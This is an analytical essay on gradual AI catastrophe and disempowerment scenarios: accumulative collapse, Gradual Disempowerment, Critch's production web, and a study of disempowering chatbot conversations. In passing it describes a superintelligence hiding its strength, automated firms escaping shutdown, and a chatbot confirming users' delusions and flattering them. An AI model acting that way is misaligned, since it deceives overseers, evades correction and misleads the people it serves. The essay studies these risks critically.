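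This is a mixed case. Society loses resilience over many years, but much of the destruction comes suddenly, after the blackout. Someone who saw only the last few weeks might take the collapse for a decisive catastrophe caused by a cyberattack.

Yudkowsky's scenario of a patient superintelligence has a similar timetable, with years of preparation before a quick disaster. During those years the machine hides its growing strength, whereas in MISTER society gets weaker and people can see most of the individual harms without grasping their combined effect. The loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, needs no final trigger.

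Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without dooming humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This helps explain why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The survivors might rebuild within a few centuries unless something stopped them, such as the shortage of easily reached coal and oil that worries Bostrom. Without such an obstacle, MISTER could be a terrible disaster from which humanity eventually recovered.

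Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is real, so a simpler model would be less realistic. She adds that researchers can look for early signs of weakening and test the hypothesis with simulations. But she doesn't estimate how much accumulated harm is too much, so for now a government couldn't use the hypothesis to work out how close it was to collapse.

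### Damage and repair

A toy calculation helps show what the accumulative hypothesis depends on. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100. Each year it loses 4 points to new harms and regains 3 through repairs, such as better computer security or retraining for people who have lost their jobs. A shock is fatal if it is at least as large as the remaining resilience. Resilience falls by one point a year, so a shock of 60, which the society could have survived at the start, becomes fatal at year 40.

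Now suppose that people repair more when more is broken. Each year they regain 3 points plus a tenth of the accumulated damage. If *D* is the damage so far, then

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + 4 - (3 + 0.1D_t) = 0.9D_t + 1$$

New harms still add 4 points of damage a year, as before, but the damage stops growing when it reaches 10 because repairs then remove 4 points a year. Resilience settles at 90, so the shock of 60 never becomes fatal.

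In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that two gradual scenarios, the accumulative hypothesis and *Gradual Disempowerment*, leave out this second kind of repair. In his view, they include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and they describe society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this comes close to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

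People form a view of a technology, decide whom to blame for its effects, and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

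He also expects conflict between people. Those who earn their living from the AI industry might defend it, while those who have lost their jobs or independence might form a movement against it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might cope with job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government might control companies' use of AI more tightly. If he is right, a single worldwide slide into helplessness would be unlikely.

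### The social singularity

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical threshold, such as the arrival of AGI or an explosive growth in machine intelligence. Most writers assume that society would be transformed at or soon after that point. Jedlička thinks the social upheaval could come first. He defines a *social singularity* as a sudden break in how society behaves, which people bring about because they expect the technological one. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so ordinary protests or a delay in passing a law would not qualify.

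He uses the example of a bank run to show how expectations can have such effects. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Predictions about AI might work the other way. If enough people believed that superintelligence was coming and would be disastrous, they might stop anyone from building it, and the prediction would not come true.

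This adds a possibility that the other scenarios mostly lack, in which years of gradual change end abruptly in something other than collapse. That ending is not clearly good, since Jedlička accepts that rulers might crush an uprising and so strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might ignore the warnings. In the toy calculation, a revolt could be a repair if it led to better laws, or another shock if it led to civil war. Jedlička also admits that he has no systematic way to work out when one mechanism will outweigh another, so the concept is more useful for adding scenarios than for choosing between them.

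A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could say that he overstates his case. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag line, and she explains that the zigzags represent local recoveries within a general decline. She also mentions resistance, though in her example citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. She claims that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage mounts. In the toy calculation, repair would then fall as damage rose. If people regained 3 points a year minus a twentieth of the accumulated damage, the shock of 60 would become fatal in year 23.

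| Year | Resilience if repair is fixed | If repair grows with damage | If repair shrinks with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 91.2 | 66.9 |
| 40 | 60 | 90.1 | 0 |

The defender could add that resilience stays near 90 in the hopeful version only while new harms remove 4 points a year. If AI spread and the harms grew to remove 8 points a year, resilience would settle at 50, and the shock of 60 would be fatal.

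The two writers therefore disagree largely about whether institutions get better or worse at repair as the damage grows, which neither measures. The machine-breakers are good evidence that people resist, but they don't settle this disagreement. They are weaker evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

He seems to be right about MISTER, however. In the scenario, two-fifths of jobs disappear, yet there is hardly any organised opposition until the power fails. Kasirzadeh gives some reasons why reform might be difficult, but not enough to explain why nearly all reform would fail for more than a decade. MISTER describes a possible route to catastrophe, but it is much weaker as evidence that the route is likely.

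### What the distinction means for precaution

For the decisive danger, Kasirzadeh recommends controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI projects and a joint plan for emergencies. For accumulating harms, she prefers a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. Governments could do both, but a measure that works against one danger may do little about the other. For example, if AI research stalled before anyone built a superintelligence, the decisive danger would recede, but companies could keep installing existing systems everywhere. Vredenburgh argues that this could still leave society vulnerable to collapse.

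She uses banks to explain why accidents may not give enough warning. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the whole system was fragile. Similarly, in the toy calculation with fixed repair, the society could survive a shock of 60 at any time in the first 39 years, and people might well take its survival as a sign that all was well.

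Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing resilience directly. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests to work out whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Researchers would have to develop a similar test for society's vulnerability to AI, which is much harder to define than a shortage of cash.

She is less hopeful about the *precautionary principle*, roughly the rule against choosing a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she argues that what the principle forbids can depend on whether one considers choices singly or together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and companies want to install a thousand AI systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Each system is allowed when considered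 alone, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%, so the thousand together are forbidden. If the systems also made one another more dangerous, as the accumulative hypothesis implies, the total risk would be higher still.

The problem arises for decisive risks too, because each slightly more capable model may add only a little to the danger. If officials consider one model at a time, they will usually see large benefits, perhaps in medicine or public services, and a tiny risk. They could instead limit the total risk, as some governments do for greenhouse gases. But they would need to know how much each model adds, and nobody can measure that reliably. Vredenburgh doubts politicians will consider the total risk anyway, given how they have handled climate change.

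That may leave accidents as the best hope of a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers she is replying to, think a frightening accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. She finds this persuasive for decisive risks, but it puts regulators in an uncomfortable position. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose, hoping for an accident, would be using the victims as a means of protecting everyone else. A regulator who left them loose only for the sake of economic growth would not be doing that, but would be relying on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds and mild enough for humanity to survive.

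## Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues posted online in January 2025, describes how people could lose control of their societies without an accident to react to. In this scenario, firms, governments and ordinary users hand work to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply. After enough of these sensible decisions, people can no longer change where their societies are going. This could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI system that plots against anybody.

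The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
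4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system can cause trouble in another, as when a rich industry buys political influence.
6. If many systems go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

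The danger doesn't require every one of these claims to be true. People could lose their influence even if AI never made an existing bad incentive worse. But much of the argument depends on the claim that institutions would treat people worse if they no longer needed their work, so that claim deserves the closest look.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

*Explicit control* is anything people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting a company or giving money to a cause. *Implicit alignment* is an institution's tendency to serve people because it depends on their labour. For example, people can usually buy coffee, although no authority has decided that it should be available. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they have jobs too.

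Governments depend on people in a similar way. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, clerks who turn up and workers to tax. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

The two kinds of influence overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. If machines can run a factory alone, a strike there won't stop production.

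*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, claims only that institutions at present give people roughly what they want. In support of this, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, points out on its page about the paper that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The paper also mentions that markets still support human trafficking and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. It argues that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they still depended on people. This is a modest claim, since a regime can starve millions before it falls.

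It is harder to say how much of this good treatment comes from being needed. The best evidence in the paper concerns *rentier states*, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. Pensioners can vote, and their children would object if the state abandoned them.

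A defender can correctly answer that pensioners live among people who still work and pay taxes, and that no society has ever put everybody in the pensioners' position. But this also means that nobody has observed the condition the argument is about, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge when they say that people have never seen the absence of implicit alignment. The rentier states make it reasonable to expect governments to become less responsive, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would stop responding altogether.

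### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The economy therefore depends on people as both workers and customers. Earlier machines didn't change this because they took over narrow jobs such as weaving, and workers moved to jobs that the machines couldn't do. A calculator, for example, still needs someone who knows which sums to do. If AI can supply that knowledge as well as do the sums, and can also do the new jobs that workers would have moved to, wages may fall permanently. Consumer spending would then fall too, and firms would have less reason to please ordinary customers.

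A firm that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations could speed up automation. If students expect software to replace accountants, fewer of them will study accountancy, and firms that can't find accountants will buy the software. The early years might still be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified trajectory in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

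Culture here includes beliefs and customs as well as art. Part of AI's appeal in this area is that chatbots can supply patience and affection at any hour, while people run short of both. Machines could also come to make and choose most of what people read and watch, and anyone who opted out might lose touch with everyone else.

The paper gives a small example of a cultural pattern that machines help to keep alive. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their writing ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out something like Sydney in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but the same process could sustain a harmful ideology. In the past, ideologies that ruined their believers tended to die out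 as they lost those believers, and this limit would not apply to an ideology that machines can carry.

AI could make a state stronger while making it less dependent on its citizens. If most tax revenue came from automated industry, a government would lose less by neglecting schools. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas obedient machines would not. Good enough surveillance might let officials stop a protest before it began. If AI systems drafted laws for other AI systems to apply, those laws could become so complicated that nobody could challenge a decision without a machine's help.

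### How one system defeats resistance in another

Governments regulate firms and voters replace governments, so these systems can check one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread harm just as easily. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. An industry that profited from replacing people could do the same, and each success would make it richer.

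Measures that protect people from one effect of AI can leave them vulnerable in another way. Suppose that machines take most jobs and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. If the state later stopped serving them, they would have less bargaining power than they had as workers. Likewise, a government might protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what machines may publish, but this would give officials a great deal of power over what citizens hear.

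These are good reasons not to assume that the checks will hold, but they don't show that the checks will fail. If the connections between systems are neutral, as Kulveit and colleagues say, a healthy democracy can still use them to restrain its industries, as people eventually did by passing laws against smoking. The argument holds only if harmful influence spreads faster than people can respond, and the same dispute about repair arose over the accumulative hypothesis. Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios underrate resistance also has some force here.

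The claim that AI would pursue bad incentives harder than people do has a similar gap, because an automated firm that responds quickly to profit should also respond quickly to fines. A company that profits from addictive videos could test far more of them with AI, and Christiano's first story depends on much the same idea. But if inspectors can detect pollution, a fine might work better on an automated firm than on a human manager who doesn't read the regulations.

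### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth, culture or formal authority, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy.

Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. Decades later it produces 21,000 units, and people direct 210. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to 1%. Machines direct nearly all the rest, perhaps towards building more computers.

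The relative loss could then become an absolute one if goods in limited supply become more expensive. Data centres need land and energy, as people do. If their demand drives the price of land up fiftyfold, a family whose income has tripled might be unable to afford a home, even if entertainment is almost free.

A government could prevent this step by reserving farmland and water for people, at a trivial cost compared with the size of the new economy. But it would have to adopt this rule and enforce it for as long as people need food.

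Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative loss of influence over culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, and some of their traditions are thriving, but these peoples have little say in the states that surround them. In the machine-made culture described earlier, which is the absolute version, machines might use people as instruments in conflicts those people couldn't understand. A government that has suffered the relative loss might be efficient and even kind, with less crime and better services. Citizens would still vote, but ministers would sign whatever the AI system had drafted. After the absolute loss, the state would treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

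### A rich humanity that decides nothing

If the relative loss of influence never got worse, people could stay comfortable while machines made every major decision. Kulveit and colleagues regard this outcome as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own goals. 80,000 Hours is less sure. It says that some kinds of apparent disempowerment might look like utopia, with benevolent machines in charge, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI successors it considered worthy.

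Someone who thinks that only welfare matters has little reason to regret the loss of control in itself. Most individuals have almost no influence over their country's direction today, and few of them worry about it. If the machines would provide for everyone forever, and do it better than people could, this person should probably accept the arrangement.

Giving managers control for ever is difficult to justify because people who cannot dismiss them must rely on them never to make a serious mistake, and on nothing ever changing their aims. Voters can remove a government only by acting together, but this power protects even the people who never vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency as a practical ability to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By the paper's test of permanence, a humanity that lets machines decide everything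 but could take the decisions back next year has lost rather little.

For other people, control matters in itself. Many adults would refuse to let a wise and generous guardian run their lives, even if they expected to be happier. The same feeling may not apply to a whole civilisation, since nobody has ever controlled one the way a person controls their own life. But many people do care about governing themselves, and for them high welfare would not fully make up for losing that control.

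The paper can't settle this disagreement because, as a footnote explains, Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They say that they don't intend to argue about whether present systems are ethical or just. The abstract of *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version that appeared at a machine-learning conference that July, also has "human preferences" where the earlier abstract had "human interests". A smoker may have a preference for cigarettes and an interest in giving them up, so the change makes it clearer that the argument is about what people want rather than what is good for them.

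The paper does not say whether the change it predicts would be for the worse by any standard other than human preference. For example, many people want cheap meat, and the economy supplies it by keeping animals in miserable conditions. An economy that stopped responding to people might also stop keeping animals this way. It would be less aligned in the paper's sense, but someone who cares a lot about animal suffering might think it an improvement in that respect. That person could accept all the paper's predictions without agreeing that the outcome would be a "catastrophe".

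Another awkward consequence of the definition is that human preferences would count as perfectly satisfied if machines gradually shaped people to want whatever the machines were going to provide. Kulveit and colleagues clearly don't regard that as success. They recognise that culture forms people's preferences, and say that one can still study its effects on human welfare. But this relies on welfare where the definition was supposed to rely on preferences, and the paper doesn't define welfare.

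### Critch's processes without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told similar stories four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result no matter which people or machines carry out its steps.

His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains in a comment as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the result better than facts about particular agents do.

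Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster, and they form a network he calls a *production web*, which needs nothing from outside. They give their human workers generous retirement packages. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a case against the companies, since antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, until everyone is dead.

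Critch then changes the details. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the strict countries either follow or lose importance. Each variant ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. He compares this pressure to a control loop, which corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

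Persuading one company to slow down may achieve nothing, because another will take its place. Persuading all of them together can be easier, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group of friends to eat somewhere else than to persuade one of them to leave the group. Critch thinks the values of individual systems are also worth working on, but he wants more attention to rules that would reduce the pressure on everybody.

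The stories help show what "nobody's fault" could mean. They are weak evidence of robustness, since Critch chose which details to vary and wrote all the endings. A variant in which the large economies agreed on a common rule early on would have ended differently. Later, in 2024, he gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, and he put most of that probability on control being lost between 2030 and 2040. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes this estimate, which is one researcher's judgment and does not follow from the stories.

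### Ownership, advice and votes

People might keep their influence by owning the machines. If wages vanish and profits soar, shareholders will have plenty of money, and firms will still want to sell them things. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Ben Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who cannot follow what their companies do may also receive income without having any control. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI's advice, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy.

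The aristocrats lost their dominance, but most did not go hungry. The comparison therefore supports a prediction of relative disempowerment rather than a quick slide into absolute disempowerment. Ownership helps less for the many people who own almost nothing, and it depends on courts that uphold it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots are legal persons with jobs and unions, and only some jurisdictions still let humans own machines smarter than themselves. Few humans in that scenario matter as owners, and humans are a small minority of consumers.

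AI advisers could warn people that they are losing influence, which 80,000 Hours lists among the reasons the problem may solve itself. If an assistant really serves its user, the user can ask whether a new policy will leave citizens powerless in twenty years and get an honest answer. Good advice would help people who don't see what is happening. It would do less for a company director who sees it but knows that her firm will go bankrupt if it alone keeps its human managers. She needs an agreement with her competitors, though AI might help with that too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could bargain for people at machine speed.

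While people can still vote and governments still command the police, parliaments can also pass laws that require human judges or tax automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures of this kind but expect most of them to be stopgaps. The more a rule cuts profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may end up weak in a world run by countries that didn't. They are also doubtful about simply giving voters more power, because voters whose opinions come from machines might use it badly.

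The *Taxonomy*'s scenario, in which humans become a minority of the electorate, assumes that humans first gave robots the vote, which they could decline to do. The more serious problem is that voters have the most leverage while the economy and the army still need them, and the economy may be doing very well during those years. A politician would have to ask people to give up some of their new prosperity to prevent a loss that hadn't happened yet. Governments sometimes manage this, but usually slowly.

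### A slow version of misaligned AI?

Some critics would say that gradual disempowerment is just ordinary misalignment, and that engineers who solved misalignment would have solved both. If an automated company ruins the air that its shareholders breathe, they would argue, its AI plainly isn't doing what the shareholders want. Critch's story is easy to read this way, because he says that the companies' true objectives are opaque collections of parameters left over from training.

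Obedient AIs can still produce a result that all their owners regret. Suppose each company's board tells its AI to stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the firm down, and every AI obeys. Every board would prefer that all firms held the meetings, but a firm that held them alone would fall behind its competitors. The boards have failed to agree with one another, and making each AI more obedient doesn't fix that. Very capable and loyal AI advisers might recognize the problem and negotiate a way out, but loyal human advisers have often failed to negotiate their employers out of arms races.

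A government with perfectly obedient robot police doesn't need its people's consent, so they could lose their influence without any machine malfunctioning. But somebody still gives the police their orders. If AI stays obedient, gradual disempowerment looks like the rule of a few humans over the rest, which may be terrible without being a loss of control by humanity as a whole. Humanity as a whole loses control only if those few lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise. Whether that counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition, but it does mean that progress on alignment would remove some of the danger.

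### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* looks for early signs of lost influence in individuals. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations. A stronger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to Claude, or hand over a personal decision.

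Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that a conspiracy was following them. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, as the paper assumes, this rate would still mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. The user was severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300.

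The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

These figures measure *potential* for harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and returned to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. They think these percentages are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

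In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. As models make fewer simple errors, fewer people may submit ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

Users gave the risky conversations more approval than average, except where they had acted on the advice and seemed to regret it. This matters for the hope that AI advisers will warn people, because a company that trains its assistant to win approval may teach it to supply verdicts and flattery. However, Anthropic's own training signal was roughly neutral in a test with 360 artificial prompts. The researchers used a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies, and this made disempowering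 replies neither much more nor much less common.

The study is large, but it covers only one company's chatbot for one week and examines each conversation in isolation. Human raters checked the AI's ratings, and over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of theirs. The scale has only four levels, though, so a case the AI rated "severe" could still be moderate. The study also doesn't compare the chatbot with other advisers, such as friends and fortune-tellers, who also tell people to leave their husbands.

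Above all, the study measures something different from what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. A person can make every decision independently and still live under a government that doesn't need her. The researchers suggest that the two are linked because teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, while the teams' output reflects the users' values less and less. The data don't test this conjecture.

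### A model of declining institutions

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a mathematical model of how institutions might lose the ability to overrule machines. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Sahoo expects AI systems that reward attention to make it worse. Experts in prevention drift away or spend their time on emergencies, officials delegate more to AI, and eventually nobody is left who could challenge what it recommends. The central equation is

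$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

where *C* is an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, and *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and lets its skills lie idle therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and after fifteen years it has about 6% of what it started with.

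With these settings, the model passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with faster ones. Formal procedures for challenging decisions delay the point to about 25 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo concludes that only the timing of the endpoint is uncertain.

That conclusion follows almost automatically from the equation, which contains losses but no gains, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. If the institution also rebuilt a tenth of its missing capacity every year, by hiring and training, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level instead of sinking towards zero, even with full delegation and idle skills. The model leaves out the key question of whether institutions do rebuild. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms produces a recovery, although the printed equation cannot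 produce one.

The evidence for the numbers is also weak. One source for the rate at which skills fade is a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total budget of under $200 billion, but the real one is in the trillions. The model is a clear statement of a worry, but it is not a good reason to expect irreversible loss by any particular date.

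### Wages as a warning sign

The broadest evidence so far is that workers' share of American income has held steady while electric motors, tractors and computers eliminated a great many jobs. A sceptic can reasonably say that people have predicted before that machines would make workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that all those machines needed people to work with them, and that the long historical record mostly covers machines of that kind.

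A steady labour share is only weak evidence against the argument that humans may gradually lose influence, for another reason. In the transition the argument describes, pay holds up well until fairly late, so the labour share might stay steady for most of the period in which people could still act. A steep fall would support the argument more than stability counts against it, but it would still be ambiguous, because the money might be going to human shareholders who spend it as they please.

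They therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. The second figure may be more informative, because a company could keep its whole staff on full pay to approve whatever the software recommends, and the labour share wouldn't change.

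## Competition, selection and drifting values

People who lose their influence to machines may still want the same things. Even if nobody rejects a set of values or argues against it, it can also disappear because the people who hold it have fewer children, or build up less wealth, than people with different values.

Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a group that grows half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else. At the start there are 99 outsiders for every member. If the gap in growth stays the same, the ratio of members to outsiders after *t* years is

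$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.005t}$$

The ratio reaches 1 when *t* = ln 99 / 0.005, which is about 920 years. With a gap of five percentage points, this takes about 92 years.

In the slower case, the group still makes up only about 4% of the population after three centuries. Its share rises fastest around parity, and even then by only an eighth of a percentage point a year, so a historian could not call any one year's events the turning point. If the outsiders' own numbers grow by half a percent a year, there are 99 times as many of them at parity as at the start. Their numbers begin to fall only if something, such as a shortage of land, limits the total population.

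The calculation assumes that children keep their parents' values and that nobody switches groups. If one member in two hundred left the group each year, the half-point advantage would disappear.

### Four causes of value change

Growth is only one of the ways in which a society's values can change. Imagine a region of quarrelling cities that persecute religious minorities in 1600 and tolerate them in 1800. At least four things could have caused the change:

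- *Selection.* The few tolerant cities attracted refugees and grew, while the others shrank. Hardly anyone changed their mind.
- *Imitation.* People in other cities copied the tolerant ones because those were rich and admired.
- *Persuasion or manipulation.* Preachers and pamphleteers set out to change people's minds. Some offered honest reasons, while others spread invented stories about the persecutors.
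- *Reasoning.* People noticed that they would object to persecution if they were the minority, and could find no difference that justified treating others that way.

The causes often work together. A preacher may persuade one city with good arguments, and its neighbours may then copy it because it prospers. But the causes should be separated because they call for different responses. Exposing lies can help protect a value from manipulation, but it does nothing about selection, since the people being outgrown by others may already reject them.

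The cause alone doesn't show whether the change was for the better. In the example, selection and honest reasoning lead to the same result.

### Activities that don't pay for themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom developed the worry behind his whimpers by examining the effects of selection. He argued that we shouldn't assume evolution will keep producing creatures who love and make music just because it has done so in the past.

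Many of the activities that people value for their own sake, such as art, games, humour and friendship, use time and energy. They persisted through evolution partly because they were useful. For example, a good dancer or a witty talker shows potential mates and allies that he is healthy and clever, and the display is convincing because it is hard to fake. If minds were software, they might prove their abilities by taking a test or letting others inspect their code. Dancing would then bring no advantage, and minds that spent their time working would outcompete minds that danced.

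Bostrom describes two ways competition among uploaded minds could end. In the first, uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the economy consists of combinations of these programs, and nothing in it is conscious. It might be far more complex and inventive than today's economy, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive labour.

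The second outcome would not necessarily be miserable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi points out that competition might select for digital workers with more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly, depending on which made them more productive.

Bostrom's remedy is global coordination under a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could forbid people to create minds that care only about growth. It could also use taxes and subsidies to make valued activities profitable. If minds that enjoy music grow one percentage point a year more slowly than minds that don't, a tax that cuts the faster group's growth by one point would keep the two groups' shares constant. The tax would have to apply everywhere, or the faster group could move somewhere untaxed.

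The drawback is that such an authority would have to control who may create new minds, perhaps for as long as minds exist, and if it governed badly, people would have nowhere else to go. It would also have to act before the minds it wanted to restrain became strong enough to resist.

The argument shows that evolution does not guarantee good outcomes, which is enough to refute complacency. It is harder to say whether the valued activities would stop giving a competitive advantage. Curiosity helps researchers, friendship helps teams work together, and a mind that enjoys a problem may solve it better. As Assadi says, the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, so there may be some connection between what is good and what succeeds. But a perfect connection would be a remarkable coincidence.

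### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson had already modelled what selection might do to people who settle space. In his model, colonists launch small craft, or "seeds", which land at stars, grow into colonies and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to arrive takes it. The colonists' values vary, and each colony chooses its own strategy.

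Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next, *T* the time between landings, and *G* the number of new colonies that a colony at the very front can expect to found. Hanson argues that the strategies that survive at the front are the ones that solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad G \geq 1$$

These colonists travel as fast as they can without dying out. If each colony at the front founded two others, some could launch their seeds a little sooner, with fewer resources, and found slightly fewer successors. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until each colony founds only one successor on average. At that point, a colony that launches a million seeds can expect all but one to fail.

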